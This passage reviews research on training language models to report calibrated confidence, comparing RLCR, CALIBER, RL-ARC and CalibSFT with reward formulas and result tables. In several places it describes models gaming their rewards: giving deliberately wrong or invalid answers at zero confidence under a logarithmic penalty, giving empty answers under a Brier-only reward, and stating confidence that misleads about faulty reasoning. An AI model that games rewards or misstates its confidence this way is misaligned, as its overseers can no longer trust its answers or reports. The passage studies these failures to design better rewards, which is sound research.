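Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)².

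The subtracted term is the Brier penalty. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last form shows why the method works. The term (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so a model that states its true chance can still earn more by finding better answers. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct.

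| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If the model improves its chance to 80% and states 0.8, the average reward rises to 0.64.

### Why a logarithmic penalty can fail

The logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule. It subtracts −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. For an answer with a 30% chance of being correct, stating 0.3 earns

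0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31

on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns exactly 0, because ln 1 = 0. The model therefore does better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong, and this remains true until its chance of being correct reaches about 65%.

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Let the reward be λz − S(q, z), where S is a proper scoring rule and λ is the bonus for a correct answer. More accurate answers never earn less, as long as the model states its true chance, if and only if

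S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

For the Brier penalty, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic penalty, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no bonus is large enough. The condition also limits how much weight developers can give to calibration. If they doubled the Brier penalty and kept the bonus at 1, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct would earn 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer would again be the better choice.

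To test the prediction, the researchers showed a model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next draw. The model could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the Brier penalty, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.

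The same collapse didn't happen on ordinary factual questions, where the logarithmic version was only slightly less accurate than RLCR (59.5% against 62.1%). The model usually had a better chance of answering those questions correctly, and it may never have found the trick during training. A model trained on the Brier penalty alone, with no bonus for correct answers, did much worse. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

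### RLCR against ordinary training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. They tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six question sets it had not been trained on, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

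| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | New tasks: accuracy | New tasks: ECE | New tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

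Ordinary training produced a model whose stated confidence was nearly always above 0.9 and did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR scored about one point lower in accuracy on HotpotQA, well within the margin of error, but greatly improved both calibration and discrimination. The separate classifier, a second model of the same size that reads the finished solution, did almost as well on HotpotQA but transferred less well to new tasks.

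An ECE of 0.21 on new tasks is still large, and it averages over errors in opposite directions. RLCR was overconfident on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where it got 12% right. It was underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right but had an ECE of 0.30, compared with 0.09 for ordinary training. The ordinary model's ECE was low because it was confident about everything and the test was easy. Its AUROC on that test was only 0.50, the same as chance, while RLCR's was 0.73. On new tasks, RLCR's confidence in mutually exclusive answers to the same question often added up to more than 1, which is impossible for valid probabilities.

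RLCR also lowered ECE on mathematics, from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no change in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). The analyses there were often generic, so the researchers made another version that first imitated 500 more specific analyses written with DeepSeek-R1. Its calibration was slightly better, but its accuracy on new tasks fell to 43.8%. This version often worked out the correct answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a prompt instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

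Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the researchers told the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.34 of an ordinary model told to write one. Skipping it also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. Training also lowered ECE on HotpotQA for two other models, from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

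### Confidence before and after reasoning

In RLCR, the model states its confidence once, after the answer. A model could also state its chance of solving a question before it starts reasoning, which would help a user decide whether to pay for a long calculation. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains both estimates. The target for the estimate before reasoning is the model's success rate over a group of attempts at the question, and the target for the estimate afterwards is whether that attempt's answer is correct. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed, the target before reasoning is 0.75 for all eight, and the target afterwards is 1 for the six correct answers and 0 for the other two.

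They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics and compared CALIBER with their own version of RLCR. They also tried swapping the two targets. The table gives the ECE of the confidence stated after reasoning.

| Test | 7B: RLCR | 7B: CALIBER | 7B: swapped | 30B: RLCR | 30B: CALIBER | 30B: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (familiar) | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
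| GPQA | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| TriviaQA | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| SimpleQA | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

CALIBER had a lower ECE than RLCR in every comparison, though the larger model had little room to improve on familiar mathematics. CALIBER's accuracy on familiar mathematics was lower than that of ordinary training, by 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the larger one. Discrimination improved less consistently. On GPQA, for example, AUROC rose from 0.618 to 0.731 for the larger model but fell from 0.601 to 0.585 for the smaller one.

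Swapping the targets made calibration worse on every new task. In the swapped version, confidence before reasoning was scored against a single result, and confidence after reasoning against the group's success rate. The first change should do little harm, because under a Brier penalty the best number to state before reasoning is the success rate with either target. The second should matter more, because a correct and a wrong answer to the same question then have the same target, so training doesn't reward the model for telling them apart. The swapped version also went through a different first stage of training, so the comparison isn't exact.

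The model adjusted its confidence after reasoning, but only slightly on average. On new tasks, the smaller model raised its confidence by 5.0 percentage points when the answer was correct and lowered it by 3.6 points when the answer was wrong.

### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for its confidence in its reasoning, r, as well as in its answer, a. With their default settings, the reward is

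1 − (1 − a)² − 0.4(a − r)² if the answer is correct, and

−a² − 0.15r² if it is wrong.

Neither line depends on whether the reasoning is correct. The reward is higher for two similar scores when the answer is correct, and for scores near 0 when it is wrong. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the expected reward is highest at about a = 0.67 and r = 0.58, so confidence in the reasoning becomes a scaled-down version of confidence in the answer. The added terms also move the best value of a slightly below the true chance of 0.70.

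In Lee and Lee's tests on new tasks, RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR (0.16 compared with 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.17 compared with 0.22 for Qwen3-8B), and its accuracy was about a point higher. AUROC stayed at 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B, so its confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When Lee and Lee shuffled this model's scores at random among its answers, the ECE on new tasks was 0.19, about the same as with RLCR's real scores. Much of the calibration on these tasks therefore reflects how high the scores are overall, and a reward that favours slightly lower scores will improve calibration wherever models tend to be overconfident.

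### Habits that survive training

Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that this seriously hinders the training of confidence scores, because models start with strong habits about which numbers to state. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers had much the same high scores as correct ones.

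They prove that the training signal for each number is

(chance of stating it) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward).

Suppose a model answers some kind of question correctly 60% of the time, but states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.6 in the other 1%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.36 for stating 0.95 and 0.24 for stating 0.6, so 0.6 is better. But because the model rarely states 0.6, the training signal favouring it is only about 0.001, compared with 0.03 if the model stated the two numbers equally often. In a group of eight attempts, 0.6 wouldn't appear at all 92% of the time.

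The results of RLCR training on Qwen3-8B fitted this account. The model chose among a few high confidence values throughout training. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC didn't improve during training, though in their final results RLCR had an AUROC of 0.82 on mathematics, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

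Before reinforcement learning begins, CalibSFT broadens the range of confidence scores the model gives. It samples 50 responses to each question and sets the target confidence for each response halfway between the success rate on that question and the response's own correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the responses are correct, the correct ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses at each confidence level. It learns the confidence scores from all of them, but the reasoning and answers only from the correct ones.

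| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46.4% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Starting from CalibSFT also improved calibration and discrimination for the four other reinforcement learning methods tested. Imitation alone wasn't enough, since its AUROC on tasks other than mathematics was below the original model's 0.66.

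CALIBER had a similar problem. All attempts in a group share the same target for the confidence stated before reasoning, so if the model states nearly the same number each time, the rewards barely differ and the model has little to learn from. In early runs, those numbers collapsed to a few values and never recovered. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained the model on this first number alone for 100 to 400 steps before adding the other rewards.

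### Creating a signal or exposing one

Confidence training may teach a model to detect its errors, or it may teach it to state something its activations already encode. The RLCR experiments give some evidence for the second explanation. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's stated confidence was uninformative (AUROC 0.50), but its answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence at 0.69, so the information was available without training the model to report it. On new tasks, though, RLCR's confidence did better than the token probabilities (0.68 against 0.60), so it can't simply be the same signal put into words.

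In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward of 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward written differently. Training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 from 88.6% to 3.9%. They also compared how the model arranged its activations before and after training, at the point where it states its confidence. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was close to 1 in every layer. Training changed little besides the probabilities of the confidence digits, which suggests that the model learned to use an existing signal.

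They also trained a model to write a warning marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. This time the activations in the later layers changed considerably, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the model had built a new internal state. However, the change could reflect learning when to write an unfamiliar marker rather than a new ability to detect errors. One of their comparisons supports this reading, because a detector that read the untrained model's activations already caught 86% of that model's wrong answers. Of the answers it flagged, 89% were wrong, compared with the 73% expected from flagging answers at random.

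Similar activations are indirect evidence, because a small change in a few directions can have a large effect on what a model states. Guo and colleagues also swapped activations between models at a single token. This kind of experiment could show which activations produce the score, but they call their results suggestive.

### Shorter reasoning as a side effect

Training a model to report its confidence can change how it reasons, even when the reward or loss has nothing to do with reasoning. In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) interrupted models partway through their reasoning, usually just before the word "Wait", and made them give a provisional answer. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would have a confidence of 0.6. They then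 trained each model to predict this number as a percentage. The loss covered only the percentage, and the training included no penalty for length and no examples of when to stop.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.1% | 65.2% | −11.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 60.8% | 60.1% | −10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% | 69.5% | −19.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.4% | 70.8% | −11.1% |

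These are averages over five tests of mathematics, science and programming, though the training used only 600 competition mathematics problems. The models wrote their reasoning normally during the tests and did not state any confidence.

Before training, Nemotron wrote a median of 1,766 tokens after its confidence first reached 0.95, though reasoning past that point seldom improved the answer. Learning to predict confidence may make a model more sensitive to that point, but the study doesn't establish that this is why its reasoning gets shorter. The content of the labels does matter. When Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the confidence labels among the training examples, Gemma's reasoning stayed the same length and Nemotron's grew by 4%. Labels that recorded only whether the provisional answer was correct lengthened Gemma's reasoning by 5.9% and shortened Nemotron's by 2.9%. On the same tests,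 the original labels shortened Gemma's by 11.7% and Nemotron's by 9.7%.

The training target was the model's own certainty rather than correctness, so the method doesn't guarantee that the confidence score is calibrated. A model that was sure of a wrong answer would learn to report that it was sure, and might stop before finding the mistake. Other kinds of confidence training don't shorten responses. Under RLCR, responses grew longer as the model learned to write its analysis.

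### Calibrated confidence in wrong reasoning

RLCR, CALIBER and RL-ARC all take their labels from final answers. In the cold store example, the cause module names the compressor when the thermostat is at fault, and the thermostat when the compressor is at fault. The system would therefore get the highest RLCR reward by stating 100% confidence for either fault, even though every cause it names is wrong.

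The reward can also penalise a more useful confidence score. The system in the earlier example answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but reaches only 48 of those answers through valid reasoning. If it states a confidence of 0.8, its average reward is 0.8² = 0.64. If it states 0.48, the chance that both the reasoning and the answer are right, its average reward is 0.64 − (0.48 − 0.8)² = 0.54. More training would move the score away from 0.48, the number that a reader of the reasoning needs.

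A written analysis of the uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the analysis is correct either. In one RLCR example, five friends watch films in different groups, and the model has to count the distinct films. It subtracts the repeats of films that all five saw but not of those that smaller groups shared, writing that it has already dealt with them. Its answer is 71, but the correct answer is 63. The written analysis describes the approach as reasonable and includes a doubt about the phrase "Every other movie they watched was different". Low confidence would be right for this answer, but a reader who followed the analysis would look for the mistake in the wrong place.

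Lee and Lee tried to measure the problem by using a model as a judge to count correct answers that had wrong or irrelevant reasoning. These cases decreased more under RL-ARC than under RLCR. But the judge accepted any reasoning that supported the reference answer, and "the thermostat failed, so this was equipment failure" meets that standard. A judge following this rule could therefore pass every swapped cause in the cold store. Lee and Lee also acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes.

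### Labels for a step or a causal claim

To calibrate confidence in a single step, someone has to record whether that step is right. If s is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence stated for it, the reward

s − (c − s)²

has the same properties as the RLCR reward, so the best value of c is the chance that the step is correct. The first s has to stay in the formula, or the model could write deliberately false steps with zero confidence. Adding up this reward over free-form reasoning would again encourage padding with trivial true steps, but a system with a fixed set of modules avoids that. In the cold store, one such reward could apply to the named cause and another to the final answer. If the named cause was right 48% of the time, a confidence of 0.48 in it would earn 0.23 on average and a confidence of 0.8 only 0.13.

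For arithmetic, a program can supply the labels. For a causal claim, the label has to match exactly what the claim asserts. An engineer can check on site whether the compressor stopped. But "the batch spoiled because the compressor stopped" also asserts that the batch would otherwise have survived, and checking that requires further evidence, such as the condition of similar batches in stores whose compressors kept running. Developers could also create incidents with known causes by switching off a compressor in a test store, much as *Cloud-OpsBench* injected faults into software. For a general claim, such as that mail raises turnout, the best source of labels would be a randomised trial.

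When experts disagree, developers could set the label to the share who name a given cause, such as 0.7 if seven of ten engineers blame the compressor. But a model trained on such labels would learn to predict agreement among engineers, which can differ from the chance that the compressor was at fault. To train confidence that the final answer depended on the named cause, developers would need separate labels from experiments that edit the cause.

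Checking the trained confidence score requires labelled incidents that were not used in training. With 100 incidents in which the system stated 70% confidence in the cause, the observed share of correct causes would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so a true rate of 62% could easily go unnoticed. The engineers also have to choose the incidents at random from all those the system handled. If they investigated only incidents where the final answer was wrong, they would miss any in which the system wrongly identified a thermostat as the cause but still reached a correct final answer.
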